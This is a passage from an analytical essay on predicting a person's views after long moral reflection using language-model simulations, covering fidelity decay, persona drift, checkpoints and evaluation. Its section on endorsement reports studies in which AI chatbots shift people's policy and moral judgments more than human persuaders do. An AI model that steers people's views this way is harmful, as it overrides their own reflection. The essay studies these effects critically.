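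A step that covers a short time may also change the simulated person a lot. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares simulated opinions with a standard mathematical model of persuasion and finds that the simulated opinions shift abruptly where the model's change gradually. If the simulated Ruth changes as much in a week as the real Ruth would in a year, dividing the decade into weeks doesn't keep the change in each step small.

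### Why simulated weeks add no information about Ruth

Multiplying the fidelities of the steps gives the fidelity over the whole distance, however the distance is divided, only if the decline is exponential, because no other smooth curve has that property. So if the slow-then-steep curve describes how real people's later views depend on their present ones, multiplying the steps is the wrong calculation.

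In Gaussian process regression, extrapolating in small steps makes predictions look more distinctive but doesn't raise their fidelity. Ruth's present answer is 80, which is 30 points above the average of 50. A single jump to 3ℓ gives a predicted endpoint of 50, while nine steps that each keep 89 per cent of her deviation give 61. But the nine steps multiply everyone's deviation by the same 0.37, which leaves the correlation with the real endpoints unchanged, so fidelity is still 0.0001.

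By the data-processing inequality, something produced entirely from a source, plus knowledge and randomness unconnected with Ruth, can't contain more information about Ruth than the source does. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, puts it this way: "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." The first simulated week comes from the interview and the model's general knowledge, and each later week comes from the weeks before it. So however many weeks the model simulates, it still can't distinguish two people who would give the same interview. Running the chain many times doesn't help either, because internal randomness adds no information about the source, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out.

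*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) derives the same limit for AI systems that diagnose pupils' mistakes in mathematics. Reasoning at length from a pupil's answer alone adds no information about which misconception the pupil has, though a new answer from the pupil can add some.

Yet reasoning in steps helps language models with many problems. A model that can't multiply 47 by 86 at once may be able to work out 47 × 80 and 47 × 6 and add the results. The question already determines the answer, 4,042, which anyone can check by dividing, but the steps let the model find it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by measuring information relative to what a particular observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create usable information for a limited observer. Similarly, translating a Welsh interview into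 English adds no facts, but it makes the interview usable to someone who reads only English.

In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Prystawski, Li and Goodman show when this works. They trained small language models on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables. Each training example showed only a cluster of neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The models predicted one member of such a pair from the other much more accurately if they first filled in the variables between them. Filling in irrelevant variables didn't help. When the clusters in the training data did not match the real links between variables, the models had no reliable steps to chain together. Their answers stayed close to the overall average for each variable, the equivalent of falling back on the prior.

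Stepwise simulation of Ruth could therefore help if the model can predict how people like her change from one week of study to the next but fails to combine those changes when it predicts her conclusions in a single jump. In that case, the steep part of the curve reflects a weakness of the simulator, and smaller steps can recover some of the lost fidelity. But models probably haven't learned these weekly changes well, because people publish their moral conclusions much more often than weekly records of how they reached them.

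Small steps can recover at most the difference between what the simulator gets from the interview and what an ideal reader would get. If that difference is about a quarter, as the regression on Ahn and colleagues' survey data suggested, small steps could raise fidelity at the endpoint from 0.075 to about 0.09.

### When errors settle and when they grow

A chain can also do worse than a jump, because later steps inherit the errors of earlier ones. Let e(t) be the gap between the simulated view and the view the real person would hold after t steps. A simple model of systematic drift is

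e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b,

where a is the share of the existing error that carries over and b is the error that each step adds. If a is between −1 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a). With b at 2 points and a at 0.9, it settles at 20 points. If a is 1, the error grows by 2 points a week and reaches 100 after fifty weeks. If a is 1.1, it is already 32 points after ten weeks and growing faster. That could happen if the simulated Ruth wrongly adopted some doctrine in the first month and interpreted everything she read afterwards in its light.

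Settling is sometimes a success. If the texts contain an argument that would bring Ruth to the same view from any starting point, early mistakes disappear. But the error also settles if the model draws everybody towards its own resting point. Suppose the simulated view moves a tenth of the way towards 60 every week, while the real Ruth would stay at 80. Then a is 0.9 and b is −2, and the error settles at −20, the gap between the model's resting point and Ruth's view. For a farmer who would stay at 20, b is +4 and the error settles at +40. After a year, both simulations are at 60. A user following Ruth's chain would see the weekly changes shrink from 2 points to almost nothing and might conclude that she had made up her mind.

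Researchers sometimes produce this effect on purpose. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds. Across nine kinds of estimate, they judged that the chains had settled after 1 to 11 rounds. In theory, if each answer combines a fixed prior with data generated from the previous answer, the chain ends up sampling from the prior wherever it started. This assumes that the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has worked out. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes such sampling from deterministic choice, for which the result need not hold.

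A chain of simulated Ruths has the same form if each week's prompt contains only a summary of the week before. Keeping the whole interview in every prompt avoids this, but ties a woman in her tenth year of study to what she said before she began. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) goes further and trains the model to return to the persona's true stance at every turn. That suits a fictional character, but a person who is reflecting must be able to change her stance.

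Keeping the description in place doesn't always stop the drift either. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds, with instructions to play the character throughout. The portrayals became less faithful, especially when the conversation consisted of everyday requests. The models' scores on a personality test moved away from the characters' scores and towards the scores the same models got when playing no character. The conversations were all short enough for the models to process in full, so lost text doesn't explain the change.

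*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. Dongre and colleagues had small models simulate customers with a fixed goal, and measured how far the models' word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same goal. The divergence levelled off instead of growing, and two reminders of the goal reduced its average by 6 to 12 per cent. They fitted a recurrence like the one above and took the result as evidence of a force that restores the model to a stable level. But the estimated carry-over was close to zero for two of the three models, and random variation around a constant level would give the same result. They also measured divergence from another language model, so even a low, stable figure would not show that a simulation was close to a person.

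### Attractor states and drifting personas

If a fading simulation falls back on the model's own tendencies, where it ends up depends on the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. The conversations started out similar across models and then diverged by model. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected runs with different random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions. They call these regions attractor-like, meaning that a conversation tends to end there. When the copies had no assigned side, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements discussed. On a scale of support from 1 to 5, Grok 4.1 stayed above the midpoint and Claude Haiku stayed below it.

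One of Ko and Geiping's measures is less informative than it looks. It divides the distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own replies. Every model scored above 1, but the score as defined can't fall below 1. Two models with the same average reply and the same spread would score 2, and half of the eight models scored less than that. The regions reflect style as well as opinion, since Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. The pull was not universal. When they assigned sides and paired different models, several models moved towards neutral positions, but Grok kept an extreme stance throughout.

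The results on differing levels of support matter most for Ruth. These models were speaking for themselves, but if the simulation becomes less faithful to Ruth over a long chain, her simulated view would probably end at such a level. This may have happened to the simulated Korean groups that finished with similar views whatever their members thought at the start.

A simulation can also drift away from the model's default behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions moved them far from it. The philosophical discussions were about AI and the models' own awareness, so this is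 not direct evidence about ethics. But requests for the model to reflect on its own processes were among the messages that caused the most drift, and simulating a Ruth who keeps examining why she believes things may cause similar drift.

The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. So the position seemed to depend more on what the user had just said than on the model's previous position. In the recurrence, this suggests that a is small and b depends on the prompt. The wording of the weekly instruction might then matter more than the number of weeks.

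Lu and colleagues also limited how far the models could move from the assistant. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. The same limit would be wrong for a simulator, because a model held close to the assistant would give Ruth the assistant's opinions.

### How much drift a chain can bear

Suppose a chain starts at the running example's fidelity of 0.6 and must end at 0.44 or more, the level that makes Ruth's range 10 per cent narrower than a stranger's. It has to keep 73 per cent of its fidelity, so each of k steps can lose at most about 32/k per cent. The table also gives a limit for drift in the average answer, allowing 10 points in total and assuming that errors add up (a = 1). With a 10-point bias, 90 per cent ranges contain the real answer about 86 per cent of the time.

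| Steps | Most fidelity each step may lose | Most the average may drift per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6, one per rung | 5.2% | 1.7 points |
| 13 | 2.4% | 0.8 points |
| 52, weekly for a year | 0.6% | 0.2 points |
| 520, weekly for ten years | 0.06% | 0.02 points |

The reply fails above these rates. The limits are lenient because they assume that Ruth's endpoint is as predictable from her interview as her present view is. A loss of 5 per cent per step exceeds the limit at the seventh step.

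That figure is realistic for some current methods. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that, with one model, simulated people switched sides between two independent answers to the same question 15 to 18 per cent of the time. Real people asked twice, ten days apart, did so 8 per cent of the time. If answers follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, switching 15 to 18 per cent of the time means that passing on a single answer loses roughly 6 to 8 per cent of fidelity. The paper's proposed method reduced switching to 7.4 per cent. By the same calculation, that is a loss of about 1.4 per cent, which would allow 23 steps. Averaging several runs before each new week would also reduce this random loss, but not systematic drift.

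Further training may reduce drift as well. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognizable each speaker was early and late in simulated civic meetings. The average change was 0.128 for models that relied on prompts alone and 0.080 for models with further training, which is still large for one simulation.

To measure systematic drift, a researcher can simulate a week in which nothing relevant happens. She starts 1,000 simulated people at views spread evenly from 0 to 100, has them read about chess, and asks for their views again. She then fits a straight line to the new views as a function of the old ones. Real people's average view should hardly change in such a week, so the slope of the line estimates a. If the line is 6 + 0.9 × the old view, the resting point is 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60. Setting the starting views by hand keeps her from mistaking random variation for a pull toward the resting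 point. She should repeat the test with different people's interviews. If the resting point is 60 for all of them, a long chain will erase the differences between them.

This test can't show whether the simulated Ruth responds to arguments as the real one would. To find that out, the researcher needs to follow real people's views over time and compare predictions made through a chain of small steps with predictions made in a single jump. Existing studies rarely make this comparison. Proma and colleagues, for example, simulated each of their three rounds separately, partly to stop errors in one round from affecting the next. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), which describes simulating people over time as an unsolved task, uses an American panel survey with six waves between 1986 and 2019. A researcher could use such a panel to predict the last wave from the first,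 both directly and through simulated versions of the waves between. However, the people in that survey weren't spending those years studying ethics.

Ruth's twelve-week programme would be a closer test. The researcher could predict 200 participants' final views both in one jump and in twelve weekly steps, then see which predictions correlate better with their actual final views. If the weekly steps did no better, there would be little reason to prefer them for a ten-year prediction. But good results would not show that weekly steps could work for much longer than twelve weeks. A loss of 0.6 per cent a week, the most that a year of weekly steps allows, would lower fidelity from 0.6 to 0.56 over the programme. With 200 people the standard error is about 0.045, so the researcher could not reliably distinguish that loss from no loss, or from one twice as large.

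## Checking the simulation against the person along the way

A chain of simulated weeks uses no information from Ruth after her interview. The fourth reply is to consult her again along the way. Ruth reflects on her own for a while, a researcher compares her new view with the simulated one and corrects the simulator, and the simulator then extrapolates only a little further. Each checkpoint adds information about Ruth that the interview did not contain, whereas calibrated ranges, ensembles and unaided steps all work from the same interview.

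The reply works only when the person being simulated can still reflect, so it doesn't help the trustees of the dead founder or a family deciding about a relative who can no longer speak.

### What a checkpoint gains

Suppose a checkpoint restores fidelity to r0, or 0.6 in the running example, because the simulator now knows Ruth's latest view as well as it once knew her interview answers. Fidelity then starts to fall again. With m rungs left to the endpoint, it ends at

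0.6 × 2^(−m/H).

To make Ruth's range 10 per cent narrower than a stranger's, this must be at least 0.436 (rounded to 0.44 earlier). The half-life must therefore be at least m / log2(0.6/0.436), or about 2.2 rungs for every rung that remains. A large ensemble whose members correlate at 0.6 lowers that minimum to 1.2 rungs. The last two columns show how much narrower her range would be in the running example, where H is 2.

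| Last checkpoint | Half-life needed, one simulation | Half-life needed, ensemble | Narrowing at H = 2, one simulation | Narrowing at H = 2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 rungs | 7.2 rungs | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Rung 4, a weekend of briefings | 4.3 rungs | 2.4 rungs | 5% | 8% |
| Rung 5, years of study | 2.2 rungs | 1.2 rungs | 9% | 16% |

The running example still fails after a weekend, even with the ensemble. After years of study, it passes with the ensemble and narrowly fails without it. The checkpoints also move the centre of the range. If Ruth is 30 points above the average at rung 5, the ensemble gives an 84 per cent chance that her endpoint is above 50, compared with 54 per cent for an interview answer 30 points above the average.

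The assumption about r0 may be too pessimistic. If answers on different days correlate at 0.6, the average of three answers correlates with a fourth at about 0.70. Asking Ruth on three different days after her weekend would then reduce the half-life needed at rung 4 from 4.3 to 2.9 rungs.

The ensemble figures are probably too optimistic, because every simulator receives the same new answer and may rely on it heavily. If that raises the correlation between simulators to 0.9, the ensemble needs a half-life of 3.7 rungs after a weekend and 1.9 after years of study, so the running example barely passes at rung 5.

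Checkpoints with a whole group let the researcher correct prior bias at that rung, but more bias may arise afterwards. If the average could easily shift by another 10 points in either direction, the 16 per cent in the table falls to 13 per cent.

### What it costs

A simulation can be checked against a person only at stages of reflection she has already reached. In the running example, the simulation becomes useful only after Ruth has studied the question for ten years, and it then covers only what remains between that point and ideal reflection. More frequent checkpoints would keep the simulation closer to her, but she would still have to do all the reflection up to the last one, so the user would have saved none of the time that simulation was meant to save by then.

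Most of the gain also comes from Ruth rather than from the simulator. Once she has reported her view at rung 5, anyone can predict without a language model that she will keep it. A simulator is useful only if it is more accurate than this "no change" prediction.

Data from other people can help correct the simulator. If 200 volunteers complete the twelve-week programme, researchers can measure the half-life over those weeks and correct the simulator's average for people who have only spent a weekend on the question. This reduces prior bias and may teach the simulator how people with interviews like Ruth's respond to the texts, but it adds no information about Ruth herself. A checkpoint also records the view Ruth actually reached, so if her reflection went wrong, the corrected simulator will repeat her mistake.

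### Predicting first and comparing afterwards

The order of events matters because a person who has seen the prediction may shift their view towards it. A protocol for Ruth's twelve-week programme could run as follows.

1. *Predict.* Before she starts, the simulator gives a probability for each range of answers she might give at week 4. Someone outside the project stores the prediction and the exact prompt.
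2. *Reflect.* Ruth reads and discusses without seeing the prediction. She does not discuss the question with the model that made it.
3. *Report.* She gives her view on three separate days, with her reasons and whatever she is still unsure about.
4. *Compare.* The researcher opens the stored prediction and scores it against her answers, against the model's prior and against "no change".
5. *Update.* The simulator receives her report and predicts week 12. Ruth still sees nothing.

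When simulating a group of people, the researcher should correct the simulator using reports from only some of them. If its predictions improve only for those people, it has learned about them as individuals. If its predictions improve for the rest of the group too, it has also learned something about reflection in general.

### Why endorsement is a poor test

The user could instead show Ruth the simulated conclusion, with its reasons, and ask whether she agrees. This takes ten minutes rather than a month, but she may agree because the text has persuaded her.

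The effect on measured fidelity can be large. Suppose the simulator knows nothing about individuals, so its answers are unrelated to the views that people would reach unaided, though equally spread out. If reading the simulated view moves everyone a share w of the way towards it, the correlation between simulated and reported views becomes

w / √((1 − w)² + w²).

When w is 0.3, a simulator with zero fidelity scores 0.39. A researcher who didn't know about the exposure would conclude that the simulator predicts people fairly well.

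Language models can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

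The follow-up results suggest waiting before asking people whether they endorse a simulated conclusion. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose a simulator predicts 80 for Ruth, who would reach 50 if left alone. A push of 12.9 points would take her to about 63, so the simulator's error would appear to be 17 points instead of 30. If the effect then faded to 1.9 points, the error would appear to be about 28. However, these systems were told to persuade, and a neutral summary of a simulated conclusion might have a smaller effect.

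Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested moral views directly in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two chatbots built from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produces the best consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone again. A harmful act did more good than harm in half the dilemmas, but not in the others. Comparing each person's judgments across the two halves gives separate scores for rule-based and consequence-based thinking.

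The table shows the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. Positive figures mean each group scored higher on its own chatbot's kind of thinking.

| Score | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Consequence-based thinking | −0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects for a single session. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and infer that people had deeply internalized the arguments, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The gap in rule-based thinking shrank by about two fifths in two weeks, and the last test used the same dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their earlier decisions. About a fifth of the original participants also failed to complete all three sessions.

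A second study, of 274 Americans, added a group that talked to no chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised rule-based thinking by 0.77 standard deviations, and the other chatbot raised consequence-based thinking by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the increase in rule-based thinking lowered support for ten of them. Agreement with legalizing assisted dying, for instance, fell by an estimated 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. These estimates are less certain than the randomized comparison because they rely on a statistical model of how the shift in thinking affected the ratings. If they are right, a simulated Ruth who argues about chickens could influence the real Ruth's views about her patients.

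People may also accept a view because someone tells them that it is theirs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then had them read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden paper slip had reversed the meaning of two statements. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Even when people had given the most extreme rating, they missed about a third of the reversals. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that participants in a Swedish election survey noticed no more than 22 per cent of their altered answers.

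Altered answers may also change what people remember. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that when people had accepted an altered answer, they later recalled their original answer in the altered direction 68 per cent of the time. When an answer had not been altered, people gave a different one the second time in only 19 per cent of cases. If Ruth read a simulated view labelled as hers, she might then misreport even what she used to think.

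A similar experiment in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), unlike the Swedish work, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. A user who does ask for endorsement should therefore also ask how confident the person is.

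AI influence can also resemble the influence of good reflection. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a study of 4,088 Americans, had participants discuss one of 12 policy topics with one of six models. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls, did not narrow after the AI conversations. The comparison also covers only average shifts, not individual ones. If Ruth wants an AI's help while she reflects, the specification can allow it, provided the AI doesn't know the simulated conclusion. The target is then her view after AI-assisted reflection.

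At the final checkpoint, a researcher can test how much participants' endorsement depends on the conclusion being their own. Half receive their own simulated conclusion, half receive someone else's, and all are told that the text may not be about them. If 70 per cent endorse their own and 65 per cent endorse a stranger's, nearly all of the agreement comes from the texts' general appeal.

Ruth's endorsement shows that she is willing to be guided by the conclusion, but not that she would have reached it herself. Still, nobody should act in her name on a forecast that she rejects after understanding the reasons.

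### How much drift a check can detect

A checkpoint can lead to a correction only if the researcher can distinguish drift from ordinary error. Suppose real and simulated answers both have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.3. The gap between a person's real and simulated answers then has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × 0.7), or about 24 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drift of δ points in the average at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researcher needs about 4,400/δ² people. A standard formula for correlations gives the number of people needed to detect a fall in fidelity from a known value of 0.6.

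| What has changed | People needed |
|---|---|
| The average has drifted by 10 points | 44 |
| The average has drifted by 5 points | 176 |
| The average has drifted by 2 points | 1,100 |
| Fidelity has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 | 56 |
| Fidelity has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 | 111 |
| Fidelity has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 | 382 |

A chain of 13 steps could tolerate a drift of only 0.8 points per step. Detecting a drift that small after one step would take nearly 7,000 people, so the researcher has to let drift accumulate before a check can detect it.

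Comparing people with their own simulations makes it possible to detect smaller drift. Lyu and colleagues calculate that 124 people in two separate groups were enough to detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, or 9 points on the chicken scale. The same number of people, each compared with their own simulation, could reveal a drift of about 6 points.

A checkpoint with one person is useful for updating the simulator but is a poor way to judge it. With only Ruth to check against, the researcher can use many questions instead of many people. If the simulator has become 10 points too lenient on everything, about 44 unrelated questions should reveal it. But an error that affects only chickens won't show up in her answers about prisons. On the chicken question, a single answer from Ruth would have to be about 46 points from the simulated one before ordinary error became an unlikely explanation.

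Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With twelve independent weekly tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent, so the researcher should set a stricter threshold for each test.

### When the simulator only repeats the last answer

After a checkpoint, the prompt includes the weight Ruth now gives a chicken's suffering, which is 70. The simulator may then freeze her view, predicting 70 for next month, next year and the end of ideal reflection. Similarly, the simulated Koreans almost stopped changing sides when a line in the prompt restated their positions.

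Another experiment by Jang and colleagues suggests that models defer strongly to words that a prompt attributes to the simulated person. They gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied the stated source. Depending on the model, 81 to 93 per cent of agents switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own previous statement. In every model, fewer switched when the prompt attributed the argument to another participant than when it gave no source. So the simulator may follow the checkpoint answer because it is labelled as Ruth's, whatever her reasons for it were. Jang and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that a model treats a restated position as an instruction.

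Simulated people also seemed too rigid in another setting. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a prompt to consider the opposing view changed their attitudes less than real people's, though slight differences in wording might explain this. The American deliberative poll can't yet show what a checkpoint would do, because Wali and Tayyab left it to future work to test models that can see their earlier answers.

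Fidelity alone doesn't reveal freezing. If real views at rungs 4 and 6 correlate as the running example assumes, a simulator that just repeats Ruth's answer from rung 4 has a fidelity of 0.3 at rung 6, the same as the formula gives for a restored simulator. But it misses any shift in the average, so if further study would move people's average from 45 to 60, the simulator's average would be 15 points too low. Repeated runs for Ruth would also all give 70, which a user might mistake for certainty.

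Two successive checkpoints can show whether a simulator keeps people too close to their starting views. The researcher gives the simulator people's views at week 4, has it predict their views at week 12, and compares the predicted changes with the real ones. If people moved by 12 points on average and their simulations moved by 2, the simulator is underestimating change. The correlation between predicted and real week 12 views, after controlling for week 4 views, shows whether it predicted who would move.

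How the researcher writes up the checkpoint may matter. Jang and colleagues got an agent's views to shift again by removing its own earlier statements from the prompt. Doing that here would discard what the checkpoint added, so a better first attempt is to present the checkpoint as a dated report: in week 4 Ruth said 70, the vet's account had impressed her most, and she was unsure whether a bird can dread what is coming. The researcher can try several versions on one group and test the best one on another.

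### Replacing the person with better evaluators

A simulation can be checked against human reflection only as far as humans can reflect. Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes an "escalating ladder" in which AI evaluators would take over from humans. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their philosophy, and developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders reward skill in reasoning rather than agreement with their own views. Developers could run several ladders and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

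The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, whose work many people can admire but few could have written. This assumption is plausible for single arguments, since finding a flaw in a proof is often easier than inventing the proof. It is less plausible for choosing between starting intuitions, where there may be no flaw to find. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should believe it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *can ai make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, questions the first step, because people don't understand philosophical problems well enough to know how to train AI on them.

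Some evidence suggests that recognition fails when the speaker is more capable than the listener. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. The listeners were members of the public in short conversations, and trained philosophers with time to check would surely do better. But each generation on the ladder has to judge systems that argue better than it does.

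Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that graders might stop being able to recognize work above their own level, and that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers who never agree. The second possibility is decisive for Ruth, because a simulated Ruth who ends at 80 and one who ends at 40 could both earn top marks, and the grading wouldn't favour the one she would become. The ladder adds no information about her, so it can't raise fidelity beyond what the interview and her checkpoints allow. It might reduce prior bias, if good reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions.

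The post also argues that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, AI should find it easier to discover, because we can verify what we would care about in certain hypothetical situations. We can do this for a weekend of briefings and perhaps for years of study, but verifying what a person would conclude at the end of reflection would require someone to have completed it.

Under a related plan in the post, from the researcher Carl Shulman, we would train AI systems with different styles of reasoning, find out which style does best on questions with known answers, and trust it on the rest. Choosing a simulator by its fidelity on the lower rungs follows the same logic. Another commenter objected that the right way to reason may differ between the two kinds of question, and that we can also ask whether a system's methods are plausible in themselves. For a simulation, that means checking the simulated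 Ruth's past predictions and also reading how she got from one view to the next, though polished reasoning would still count for little.

To apply the ladder to Ruth, each evaluator would have to recognize reflection that is better than its own and recognize it as hers. Researchers could test both abilities with human participants. To test the first, people who have spent a weekend on the chicken question could rank anonymous essays by people who have spent twelve weeks on it. If their rankings match those of experienced philosophers, that would be some evidence for the ability. To test the second, friends who haven't discussed the question with Ruth could try to pick out her essay from several that reach the same conclusion, after an editor has removed personal details and evened out the style. If they do no better than chance, there is little reason to expect an AI evaluator that knows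 her only from an interview to succeed.
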